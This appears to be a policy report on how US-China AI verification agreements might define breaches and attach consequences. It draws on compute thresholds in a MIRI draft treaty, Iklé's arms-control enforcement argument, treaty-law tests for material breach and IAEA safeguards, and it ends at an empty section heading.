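# Defining violations and consequences in verification agreements for AI development

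## Why an AI agreement has to say what follows a breach

In an AI verification agreement, states limit some part of their work on artificial intelligence, or report it to one another, and accept checks on whether they comply. The United States and China have no such agreement, though researchers have outlined several for them. Some of these outlines start from the danger of the technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suppose that governments come to take seriously the risk of catastrophic harm from advanced AI, up to human extinction, and that some still see an advantage in cheating on the limits they adopt. Others start from rivalry, where each government wants to avoid learning too late that the other has pulled ahead.

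These proposals usually regulate training. Developers train an AI model by running a very long computation that sets its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. They measure the size of this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. "Compute" means both this quantity and the hardware that supplies it. A compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a state has to declare a training run, get approval for it or refrain from it. Draft treaties from 2025 and 2026 propose figures for this threshold.

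Governments would presumably rather regulate what a model can do than how much compute is used to train it. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an ideal agreement might let a project go ahead only after other states had accepted its safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. They judged in 2024 that AI safety was too poorly understood for that, and used training compute as a stand-in. A large practical advantage of training compute is that outsiders can see it. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, describes a frontier training run as a fairly visible industrial event because it takes thousands of advanced chips, with matching power, cooling and networking, and leaves evidence before the model is finished.

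The verification that Scher and Thiergart propose resembles an audit. Inspectors first locate the AI chips by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. They track chips more than buildings because a state might hide a data centre, and because developers are learning to spread one run over many sites, so several facilities of perhaps 5,000 chips each could do the work of a large one. The chip supply chain is narrow, which makes it easier to monitor. Each data centre then keeps a record of what its chips have done, and inspectors test the record, for instance by re-running a sample of the work on machines that both sides trust. If the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run, inspectors can conclude that the known chips did not carry one out. When the two researchers wrote, most of these tools still needed years of development,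 and some of the low-technology substitutes, such as physical inspection, require extensive access.

Compute will also become a worse proxy for capability over time. Developers find ways to get the same capability from less computation, and a reasoning model can gain new abilities by computing for longer when it answers, without a new training run. Daley therefore treats training compute as a warning indicator rather than a measure of capability.

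Monitoring is the collection of information about what a party is doing, for example by counting chips and reading registers. Verification is the judgement, from that information and any other evidence, of whether the party is keeping the agreement. Daley uses an episode from nuclear history to show why the two differ. In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States was asking for seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the site, but an inspector might also be a spy. Each number was a political decision about how much doubt a government would accept, rather than a figure derived by technical experts. The treaty that the parties signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

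Neither monitoring nor verification settles what the parties do once they conclude that one of them has cheated. Scher and Thiergart put enforcement outside their study, along with matters such as benefit sharing and scientific collaboration, which is sensible for a technical report. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, also concentrate on checking. They ask how a broad governance goal can become a concrete claim that another country can test, and compare methods that rely on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Someone still has to define the consequences, and there is an old argument that checking achieves little without them.

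### A reference case

Daley includes the consequences in his example from the start. He imagines an agreement between the United States and China that lets each country train models of any size. It forbids training runs above a set quantity of computation on covered chips unless the country declares them in advance and allows monitoring.

National law in both countries would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep records that reveal any tampering. A jointly controlled technical secretariat would receive a narrow set of these records, compare them with chip inventories and other monitoring, and ask for managed access (a visit with limits on what the inspectors may see) when the evidence pointed to a breach. The two governments would also agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what would follow. Daley says little about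 the consequences except that they should be graduated, and gives tighter inspection and the suspension of reciprocal market access as examples. He is more definite about timing. If the monitors discover a forbidden run only after the model exists and somebody has copied it, their finding is informative but too late to serve as a warning.

Daley calls the case deliberately demanding. It is also simplified, since a working regime would need the cooperation of other countries that host chips and cloud services. Its largest assumption is that both governments already want mutual warning. Daley thinks this plausible if both expect to go on developing AI, if neither expects a small temporary lead to become a lasting monopoly, and if the burden of an emergency effort to catch up with a surprise would outweigh anything concealment could gain. The bargain fails if a lead in frontier AI proves decisive,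 because warning would then help the country that is behind and the country in front would have no reason to sign. Daley assumes that a workable bargain exists and does not try to prove it.

Daley gives reasons to doubt that monitoring can be good enough to make up for vague consequences. The cluster that trains a commercial model may also serve intelligence analysis or military programmes, so an inspector who checks the size of a run may learn how fast a state can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. A government that fears this will restrict the data it hands over, which leaves doubt about its compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand a stricter standard of proof, which requires more intrusive access and revives the fear of spying. Better analytic tools help the monitor infer secrets as well as catch violations. If he is right, detection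 in an AI agreement will stay imperfect and expensive, and deterrence will depend more on what a violator expects to happen after a breach.

### What deters a violator

Fred Iklé made the general case in 1960, when American officials were arguing over how to detect violations of a proposed nuclear test ban. His RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), argues that the risk of detection will not deter a potential violator unless he fears that the consequences will outweigh his gains. It sorts the possible consequences into four kinds: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without an agreement, and measures that go further than restoration. Iklé followed the memorandum with an article in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, "After Detection—What?". *Revisiting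 Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, by the security analyst Brad Roberts (2001), sets out the article's reasoning at length.

Iklé argued that even if an inspection system makes detection very likely, a government considering cheating will still think about what happens after it is caught. It will cheat if it believes that it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". Designers of an agreement should therefore study how a violator might escape the penalty as well as how it might escape the inspectors.

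Iklé then reviewed the available reactions and thought most of them were inadequate. World opinion is weak because people soon forget. Economic and political sanctions may restrain a cautious government but will have less effect on an adventurous one. They are also hard to keep up, because the injured country has other business with the violator and may not want to risk long-term policies over an evasion that has already succeeded. International organisations might help keep the enforcers united, though a violator could also exploit their weaknesses. By Roberts's account, Iklé doubted that political and economic sanctions would hold at all without military measures behind them.

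Those military measures come in two kinds. Restorative measures put the injured country back where it would have been without the agreement. For example, if one side tests weapons in secret, the other resumes its own testing. The problem, which Iklé summarized from the cheat's side as "heads you lose, tails we're even", is that a cheat gains an advantage if nobody notices and only loses that advantage if somebody does.

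However, a violator who brings the agreement down loses whatever the agreement was worth to it. A government that signed for show loses nothing, but one that really wants warning of its rival's training runs, as Daley's case requires, has a real loss to fear, which should deter it somewhat. How much is hard to say, and the loss would have to be weighed against the gain from a secret lead. Restoration also assumes that the injured party can get back to where it was. A country that discovers a rival's secret run after the run has ended is free to start its own, but it starts late, and the rival keeps the model.

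Punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. Iklé expected a proven violation to remove the injured country's doubts about the violator's hostile intentions. The injured country would then give up negotiated restraint and spend heavily on arms, so the violator would have to weigh its short-term gain against a possible later reversal of its military fortunes. This should deter much better than restoration, because a violator that is caught loses by cheating. But the injured country must show, in Iklé's words, an "evident determination to make a double sacrifice": a heavier economic burden for defence and the risk of more intense military competition. A government that doubts its victim's willingness to do this has little reason to fear the threat. Iklé called the whole set of measures "a program to deter evasion" and, as Roberts reads him, was pessimistic about its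 chances.

The double sacrifice would take a different form in AI than in trade, where suspending market access hurts exporters in both countries. A party to an AI agreement might threaten to answer a forbidden run with a larger one. That threat is fairly believable under Daley's agreement, which permits large runs anyway. It is much less believable if the parties signed because they thought such runs dangerous to everyone, since carrying it out would add to the danger they had agreed to reduce. The penalties that parties can credibly threaten therefore depend partly on the agreement's purpose.

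This is a large part of the case for settling consequences in advance, while the parties are still willing to bind themselves and before an injured government has to weigh the drawbacks of responding. In *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, a study of four violations between 1919 and 2009, Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) recommend that the United States work out which breaches of an agreement are likely and how it would respond to each. They admit that a government may be reluctant to be seen preparing for its partner to cheat, but think that preparing sends an essential deterrent message. One of their cases fits Iklé's argument closely. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, an illegal early-warning radar seemed very unlikely, because the other side would almost certainly see it. The Soviet Union later built one near Krasnoyarsk.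 Koch and colleagues conclude that it went ahead despite the likelihood of detection because it assumed it could live with the American response. As they acknowledge, all four of their cases are violations, so the study cannot show how often fear of a response has kept a government from cheating.

### Iklé's question forty years on

Roberts asked in 2001 whether Iklé's pessimism still held, and listed nine changes, some of them encouraging. Iklé had written about one proposed measure, and the United States had since joined more than thirty. Many of these came with standing bodies to handle compliance questions, which Iklé had not foreseen. Examples include the Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1972, and the organisation that investigates alleged breaches of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United Nations Security Council had become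 the last resort under the main treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Governments had also learned something about when sanctions work.

Other changes had made enforcement harder. It is usually clear whether a nuclear test has taken place, but the line between permitted and prohibited work in biology is murky, and much of that work goes on in private facilities. A computing cluster that serves both commercial and military users poses a similar problem. Treaties with many members also include states that a given violation does not threaten. Middle Eastern countries showed little interest in North Korea's breaches, and East Asian countries showed little in Iraq's. Iklé had wanted evidence that the public would see as authoritative and impartial, but by 2001 many American allies distrusted Washington's accusations. This was partly because the Reagan administration had failed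 to persuade them of its "Yellow Rain" charge, that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts adds that other governments must sometimes find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to act on it.

Even the restorative measure had become doubtful in some cases, because the threat depends on a country being willing to do the forbidden thing itself. The United States had given up biological weapons in 1969 and saw little value in having them back, so it was not going to respond to a Russian violation by rebuilding its own stock.

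He concluded that the problem had hardly changed, although its context had changed fundamentally. Some states still signed agreements intending to cheat, and few violators had returned to compliance except after a change of regime, as Russia did. His limited optimism rested largely on who the violators were. The worst offenders of the 1990s, Iraq and North Korea, were isolated states that the major powers could in principle unite against. An agreement between the United States and China would lack that advantage, because the violator would be a major power with a veto on the Security Council. In this respect, it would more closely resemble Iklé's world of two armed rivals.

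### Diplomacy in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no public agreement between the United States and China defines a breach of an AI commitment or attaches a consequence to one, though the two governments have started talking about AI. China's commerce ministry announced in September that they had held a first dialogue on AI within their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, they agreed on a further dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The United States calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026); "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The official statements say the purpose is to exchange views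 on risks and benefits (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The pledge covers the use of AI in war but not the training of AI. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the pledge would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

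This evidence does not clearly show whether Daley's condition holds. The incident channel suggests that both governments see some value in warning each other. But Bessent also said, in the remarks AsiaOne carried, that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. That same week, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips. These positions seem more consistent with a government that expects to benefit from its lead.

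Wider efforts are no more specific about breaches. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no common risk limits, The Next Web reported that month, and neither the United States nor China signed. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global framework on AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but the unfinished business AsiaOne lists for that meeting is about tariffs.

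## Listing the prohibited acts and counting compute

An agreement has to list breaches before it can attach consequences to them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) covers two: unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres. A run may be unauthorised because it is too large or because nobody licensed it, and an accuser would need different evidence in each case.

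*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a much longer list of prohibited acts. It is a full draft agreement, with a commentary on each article, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

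The draft's central rules set numerical limits on compute. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must report it beforehand, hand over the code, give supervised access to the data, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission. Any chip cluster with more computing power than 16 H100-equivalents must be housed in a declared and monitored facility. One H100-equivalent is the computing speed of a single Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

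Scher and colleagues call these figures guesses. They put the ban slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025. They expected models under that level to be harmless with the algorithms of the time, and they wanted some margin. Only four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared in *How to Catch a GPU* name a threshold, and their bans start anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so some of these bans would stop current frontier training and others would allow even larger runs.

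The table sets out the main acts that the MIRI draft forbids, with the evidence that an accuser would need for each.

| Act | Rule in the MIRI draft | What an accuser has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Run above the threshold | No training run above 10^24 FLOP; no further training of an existing model above 10^23 | That the chips were training a model, and that the total passed the limit |
| Undeclared run | Report and approval before any run above 10^22 | That a run of this size took place without approval |
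| Undeclared chip cluster | All clusters above 16 H100-equivalents in declared facilities within 120 days | That the chips are at a site missing from the register |
| False declaration | Chip register updated every 90 days; code and a FLOP estimate for each reported run | That the declaration differs from the chips or the work |
| Interference with monitoring | No interference with other parties' satellites and remote sensing; no deliberate concealment | The interference itself or, for concealment, the purpose as well |
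| Refusal of access | Entry to a suspected site within 24 hours of the decision to inspect | That inspectors asked and did not get in |
| Banned research | No prohibited work that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification | What the researchers did and where it would lead |
| Retaliation against whistleblowers | No dismissal, threats, prosecution or other reprisal for a report made in good faith | That the report was the reason for the treatment |

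Smaller duties include giving 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and counting broken chips as working until the coalition has certified their destruction. Governments also answer for private companies, since each party promises not to "permit" a forbidden run by anyone in its jurisdiction. A government that discovers such a run must stop it and report it. The draft leaves open whether a government that failed to notice a run has permitted it.

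### Breaches that are easier to prove

Forbidden training and banned research are substantive breaches because they are what the agreement exists to prevent. Most of the other acts in the table are procedural breaches, which break rules meant to make forbidden training visible. The balance between the two depends on the agreement's terms. Daley's reference agreement permits declared runs of any size, so almost every breach of it would be procedural.

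To prove that a party trained a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, an accuser needs to know how many chips were used, for how long, how heavily and in which number format, and that they were training a model rather than running one. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors could estimate total FLOP from the energy reaching a data centre, though perhaps only accurately enough to detect large violations. An undeclared cluster is much easier to prove. If inspectors find 200 H100s in a building missing from the register, they can prove the breach by counting the chips, without knowing what the chips computed.

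Enforcement also depends on finding the sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably identify sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more, which draw about 10 megawatts and need large, visible cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hotel or supermarket, and 100 fit inside a 12-metre container. Intelligence agencies may do better, because the figure of 10,000 rests on one open-source study, whose classifier missed every site below 10 megawatts in its sample. But MIRI's cluster limit is about 600 times smaller than that figure, and Scher and colleagues calculate that a hidden site with 1,000 H100s could complete a forbidden run in about 12 days. They rely on sales records, interviews and informants to find clusters of this size, which is one reason to include retaliation against whistleblowers in the list of prohibited acts.

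An agreement can attach consequences to a procedural breach, so that no one has to prove a substantive one. The MIRI draft also uses a legal presumption. Its first article forbids parties to seek superintelligence, and showing a violation would ordinarily require proof of what a government or company intended. But under the definitions in its second article, development that exceeds the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A violation can therefore be established by counting the operations used in training, without proving intent.

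This presumption helps the accuser, but it treats accidental and deliberate violations alike. If a laboratory misjudged a fine-tuning job and passed 10^23 FLOP by accident, the draft would presume that it wanted a system capable of destroying humanity. The laboratory would have no procedure for rebutting the presumption. The draft also leaves unclear whether the "limits" include the duty to report. If they do, an unreported run of 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a fiftieth of the banned size, carries the same presumption as a run above the ban.

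Procedural breaches often have innocent explanations. A government that refuses access may be hiding a forbidden run or protecting an unrelated military computing centre. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects some states to resist opening such centres whether or not they have anything to hide. An agreement that relies on procedural rules therefore needs a way to grade breaches by seriousness.

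### How the draft changed

An earlier version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This version has the same FLOP thresholds, limit of 16 H100-equivalents and presumption about superintelligence, but it differs in several ways that affect which acts are violations.

In the earlier version, a reported run is approved if an international agency does not respond within 30 days, unless the agency has asked for more time. A developer could then start on the thirty-first day without a violation, but under the November draft it would be in breach because it lacks the two inspectors' signatures. That draft also limits the memory of an unmonitored cluster to 1,280 gigabytes, as a precaution against training spread over many small sites.

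The research ban became narrower. The If Anyone Builds It version restricts any improvement to frontier methods that would raise capability or efficiency, along with all research into AI other than machine learning. The later version restricts improvements to training methods that would "significantly" increase capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the computation required. This leaves more ordinary science unrestricted, but it also gives an accused party more room to dispute a violation, since reasonable experts could disagree over what is dramatic. Perhaps to compensate, Scher and colleagues added a list of approved techniques for runs above 10^22 FLOP. An inspector can more easily check whether code uses an unlisted method than judge whether a piece of research was significant.

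### What counts towards the total

A FLOP threshold is of little use unless the parties agree on what to count. The MIRI draft counts any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but it needs further rules for the cases below.

**Number format.** Chips calculate faster but less precisely when they store each number in fewer bits. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second (990 TFLOP/s) in a 16-bit format and roughly twice as many in an 8-bit one. If the agreement converted everything into 16-bit equivalents, a developer could halve its official total by training in 8 bits. The draft therefore counts the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

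The choice of format changes how long a cluster needs to reach a threshold. Take the largest cluster that may go unmonitored, 16 H100s, and suppose that it achieves 50% utilisation, meaning half its theoretical speed. In a 16-bit format it performs

16 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

A cluster at the size limit would reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP after about 15 days and the ban at 10^24 FLOP after about four years. Scher and colleagues give 7.3 days and two years because they assume 8-bit training. On either assumption, the cluster limit supports the FLOP limit, because a forbidden run on a small cluster would be impractically slow and inspectors can therefore leave small clusters alone.

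**Post-training.** Developers usually train a model further after its main training run. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the original computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. The draft would let people keep using these models but is meant to prevent large improvements to them. It caps post-training at 10^23 FLOP, below its limit for main training runs, and counts all training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. For a model that originally took 10^26 FLOP, the cap is 0.1% of the original run.

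However, the limit applies to each run separately, and the draft does not require anyone to add successive runs together. A developer might improve an old model through many runs, each too small to report. Keeping a running total of the compute used for each model would close this gap, but it would require a record of which earlier models every model was built from.

**Split runs.** Under the draft, chips form a single cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if somebody has networked them to work together. Parties may not rotate chips among sites to defeat monitoring. These rules deal reasonably well with one operator who scatters its hardware, but there is no rule for adding up a run that several firms divide between them. If three firms each trained part of a system with 5 × 10^23 FLOP and then combined the parts,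 none would have exceeded the ban. All three would have needed approval, so inspectors might notice the connection, but the draft does not require them to treat the parts as one run. Barnett suggests limiting memory or lowering the cluster limit if distributed training improves, and perhaps asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic between sites.

A related problem is distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one and gets similar abilities for much less computation. Producing those outputs changes no parameters, so on a plain reading of the draft, the computation used to produce them does not count towards the new model's total.

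**Computation after training.** The draft does not count the computation that a reasoning model uses to produce its answers. Scher and colleagues left the use of existing models largely unrestricted because they judged that the models of August 2025 could do little to advance the creation of superintelligence. That judgement is likely to become outdated quickly. Barnett, also at MIRI, wrote a year later that companies were racing to automate AI research, and that once a model could do this, inference (the running of a trained model) would need monitoring. But he adds that if dangerous results need a great deal of inference, only large clusters could produce them, and inspectors would already be watching those.

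### How a fixed threshold loses its meaning

The MIRI draft assumes that training efficiency improves threefold each year. That rate goes back to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which examined more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months.

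At that rate, a capability that once took 10^24 FLOP takes about 1.1 × 10^23 after two years. The 16 H100s that needed four years now need about 160 days, or 80 in an 8-bit format. The run is also well below the banned level, so it is lawful if the inspectors approve it.

The true rate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' 90% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 2 to 22 months, equivalent to a 64-fold to 1.5-fold improvement each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold. *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives several-fold a year and possibly tenfold or more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models and found a median of about tenfold, with a range from 2 to 400, but its authors consider the method quite unreliable. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress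 Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a high estimate for 2023 to 2025 that includes improvements in post-training, which Ho and colleagues did not measure.

The next table applies four of these rates to a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP when the agreement begins.

| Improvement per year | Compute needed after two years | Time on 16 H100s (16-bit, 50% utilisation) | Time until the capability needs only 10^22 FLOP |
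|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end, *International AI Safety Report 2026*) | 2.5 × 10^23 | 1 year | 6.6 years |
| 3× (Ho and colleagues, rounded) | 1.1 × 10^23 | 160 days | 4.2 years |
| 10× (median, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 10^22 | 15 days | 2 years |
| 60× (MIRI) | 2.8 × 10^20 | 10 hours | 1.1 years |

The last column matters most for defining a violation. Once a capability needs less than 10^22 FLOP, a developer can produce it without breaking any training limit or telling anyone. The cluster limit also weakens over time. If the compute needed for a capability falls threefold each year, the parties would have to cut the limit from 16 H100-equivalents to fewer than two within two years to keep the same protection, and inspectors would then be looking for single machines.

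These projections may be too pessimistic if an agreement were in force. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), much of the measured progress may come from the growth of computing budgets, because the most important innovations of 2017 to 2023 helped mainly at large scale. Training compute for frontier language models is growing about fivefold a year (Epoch AI, *Trends in AI*). A ban at 10^24 FLOP would end that growth, and efficiency might then improve more slowly. But the agreement would also give developers a new reason to look for methods that work well at small scale.

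Scher and colleagues prohibit research rather than rely on the slowdown, because a compute limit erodes without such a ban. Barnett also thinks that some research restrictions would be necessary for any restraint lasting more than a few months. The compute limit, the clearest rule in the draft, therefore depends on the research ban, which is one of the vaguest. Enforcing the ban might still be feasible while research needs people with scarce skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Enforcement becomes much harder if AI systems can do the research.

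### Who may change the threshold

An agreement can give someone the power to lower a compute threshold instead of fixing it permanently. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the coalition's technical body may change the FLOP thresholds, the cluster limit and the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change expires after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council's first members are the United States and China, and either can veto the change. In the earlier If Anyone Builds It version, a majority of a 15-member council could confirm the change after trying for 24 hours to reach a consensus.

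Thirty days is fast enough for gradual progress. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it drops by about 9% in thirty days, and even at sixtyfold a year it drops by less than a third. Sudden jumps are more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute 7.2-fold on its own, equal to about two years of average progress. The technical body could respond to such a discovery at once, but the old threshold would return after a month if either government objected, and a government whose laboratories had made the discovery would have a strong motive to object.

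A quick change also creates new violators. If the reporting threshold falls from 10^22 to 10^21 FLOP, a university halfway through a run that needed no permission the day before may find itself in breach. So may the owner of 12 chips if the cluster limit drops to eight, a figure that Scher and colleagues mention as a possible revision. The draft allows 120 days for the first round of declarations but sets no grace period for later changes. A grace period for existing owners and runs in progress would have little downside, and it would separate people caught out by a new rule from those who meant to evade it.

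### Defining the breach by capability

Revision would be less urgent if the agreement prohibited dangerous capabilities directly. Scher and colleagues would prefer this, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. A developer could therefore break the rule without knowing it, and an inspector could establish the breach only once the model existed. By then it may be too late to remedy the breach by deleting the model. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Ordinary training leaves many copies of a model on different chips, and even the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte each.

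The tests are another difficulty. Barnett notes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities, and that researchers struggle to translate a score into a level of risk. A model's score can also rise after training if somebody finds a better way to prompt it, so a model that was lawful when finished might later become unlawful without any further act by its developer. An accused party would have more room to dispute a test result than a count of chips, because it could challenge the choice of test, the prompting and the pass mark.

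Capability is probably more useful as a reason for official decisions than as the definition of a breach. A proposal by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, included in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, requires a licence for modifications that increase a model's capability, regardless of how many FLOP they use. The MIRI draft lets the technical body test models from declared runs and use the results to revise the thresholds. The body may also order a pause if a run shows "worrisome" capabilities or behaviour. The parties might disagree about whether the capabilities were worrisome, but an inspector can easily check whether the developer stopped when ordered to. This works only for runs that the technical body knows about, so the parties would still need the rules on chips and declarations to catch secret runs.

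## Deciding which breaches are significant

The parties need to decide which violations are significant, meaning serious enough to call for the agreement's heavier consequences. A laboratory that exceeds a limit by 2% and a government that trains a model in a hidden building have both broken the agreement, but few people would want the same response to both. Negotiators of other treaties have faced this problem, and an AI agreement could use four of their tests.

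### Four existing tests

If an agreement doesn't set its own test for which breaches are significant, general treaty law applies. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980) defines a material breach as either a repudiation of the treaty that the convention does not allow or the violation of a provision that the treaty needs in order to achieve its object or purpose.

In a two-party treaty, a material breach gives the other party grounds to end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. In a treaty with more members, the others can do this by unanimous agreement, either towards the violator alone or among all parties. A party "specially affected" by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. Any other party can suspend its own obligations if a breach by one member "radically changes the position of every party". A government using these rights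 must give written notice and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months for objections. It can lose the rights if it learns of the breach and then acts as though it had accepted it.

The test in Article 60 is rather blunt because it depends on which provision a party broke, regardless of by how much. On a literal reading, a training run 1% over the threshold in a ban on large runs is a material breach. Whether a breach is material also depends on the treaty's purpose. Daley's reference agreement is meant to provide warning, so a late declaration might well be material there. It would matter less under the draft by Scher and colleagues, which is meant to prevent superintelligence. However, Article 60 doesn't override a treaty's own provisions on breaches, so negotiators can write a better test.

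Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, puts more emphasis on harm. If a member's compliance is in doubt, the Executive Council can ask it to fix the problem by a deadline. A member that misses the deadline may lose some of its rights under the convention. The members' conference can recommend collective measures where prohibited activities may cause "serious damage to the object and purpose" of the convention, and it must take "cases of particular gravity" to the United Nations. The article defines neither phrase. The lowest-level trigger, though, is a failure to correct the problem, which is easier to judge than gravity.

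The American standard of "effective verification" includes a time requirement. The diplomat Paul Nitze gave the usual definition at Senate hearings on the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of land-based missiles. He said verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". In *Presidential Report to the Congress*, the physicist David Hafemeister quotes this definition and applies it to past cases, counting the Krasnoyarsk radar as a clear violation with no military significance.

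Military significance depends on the strength of the injured party as well as on the breach. According to The Washington Times (2010), the State Department told Congress in 2010 that Russian cheating on a new treaty would not be significant because American nuclear forces were so large. A country with ten times its rival's computing power might likewise have little to fear from one small secret training run.

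The most exact test comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its "significant quantity" is roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the agency can no longer rule out that a state could make a nuclear bomb. The agency also estimates a conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb components. It cautiously assumes that the state has already built the necessary plants, tested the process and made the other parts of the bomb.

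| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium oxide and other pure compounds | 8 kg | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium metal (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The time allowed for detecting a diversion should roughly match the conversion time, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, though the IAEA may accept a longer detection time in a state where it has found no undeclared nuclear activity. The agency's inspection goal for a facility therefore has a quantity part and a timeliness part. The quantity part concerns whether a significant quantity has gone missing over an accounting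 period. The timeliness part requires periodic checks during the year, so that nobody can take a significant quantity all at once and finish converting it before an inspector returns.

### Working back from the harm

Article 60 is based on the text of a treaty, while the other tests are based on a harm. For the IAEA, the harm is one nuclear bomb. The agency estimates how much material a bomb might need and how long the work would take, and uses both estimates to decide how often inspectors visit. Nitze's standard is based on a change in the military balance, but it has no fixed numbers. The Chemical Weapons Convention identifies the harm and leaves its members to decide how much of it makes a breach significant.

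What an agreement should count also depends on the harm its parties fear. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) explains that the American and Soviet negotiators were mainly worried about a surprise attack that would destroy one side's ability to retaliate. They therefore counted missiles, submarines and bombers, but not stored warheads, which nobody could use in such an attack.

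Even the nuclear figures depend partly on policy. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8 kg, because the department makes different assumptions about the adversary. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often. Moore calls any change politically charged, since the agency is chronically short of money. He also warns that people often mistake the significant quantity for the minimum needed to make a bomb. A state might be able to build one with less, which would leave a gap in the system that somebody should keep under review.

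### How much computation gives a dangerous lead

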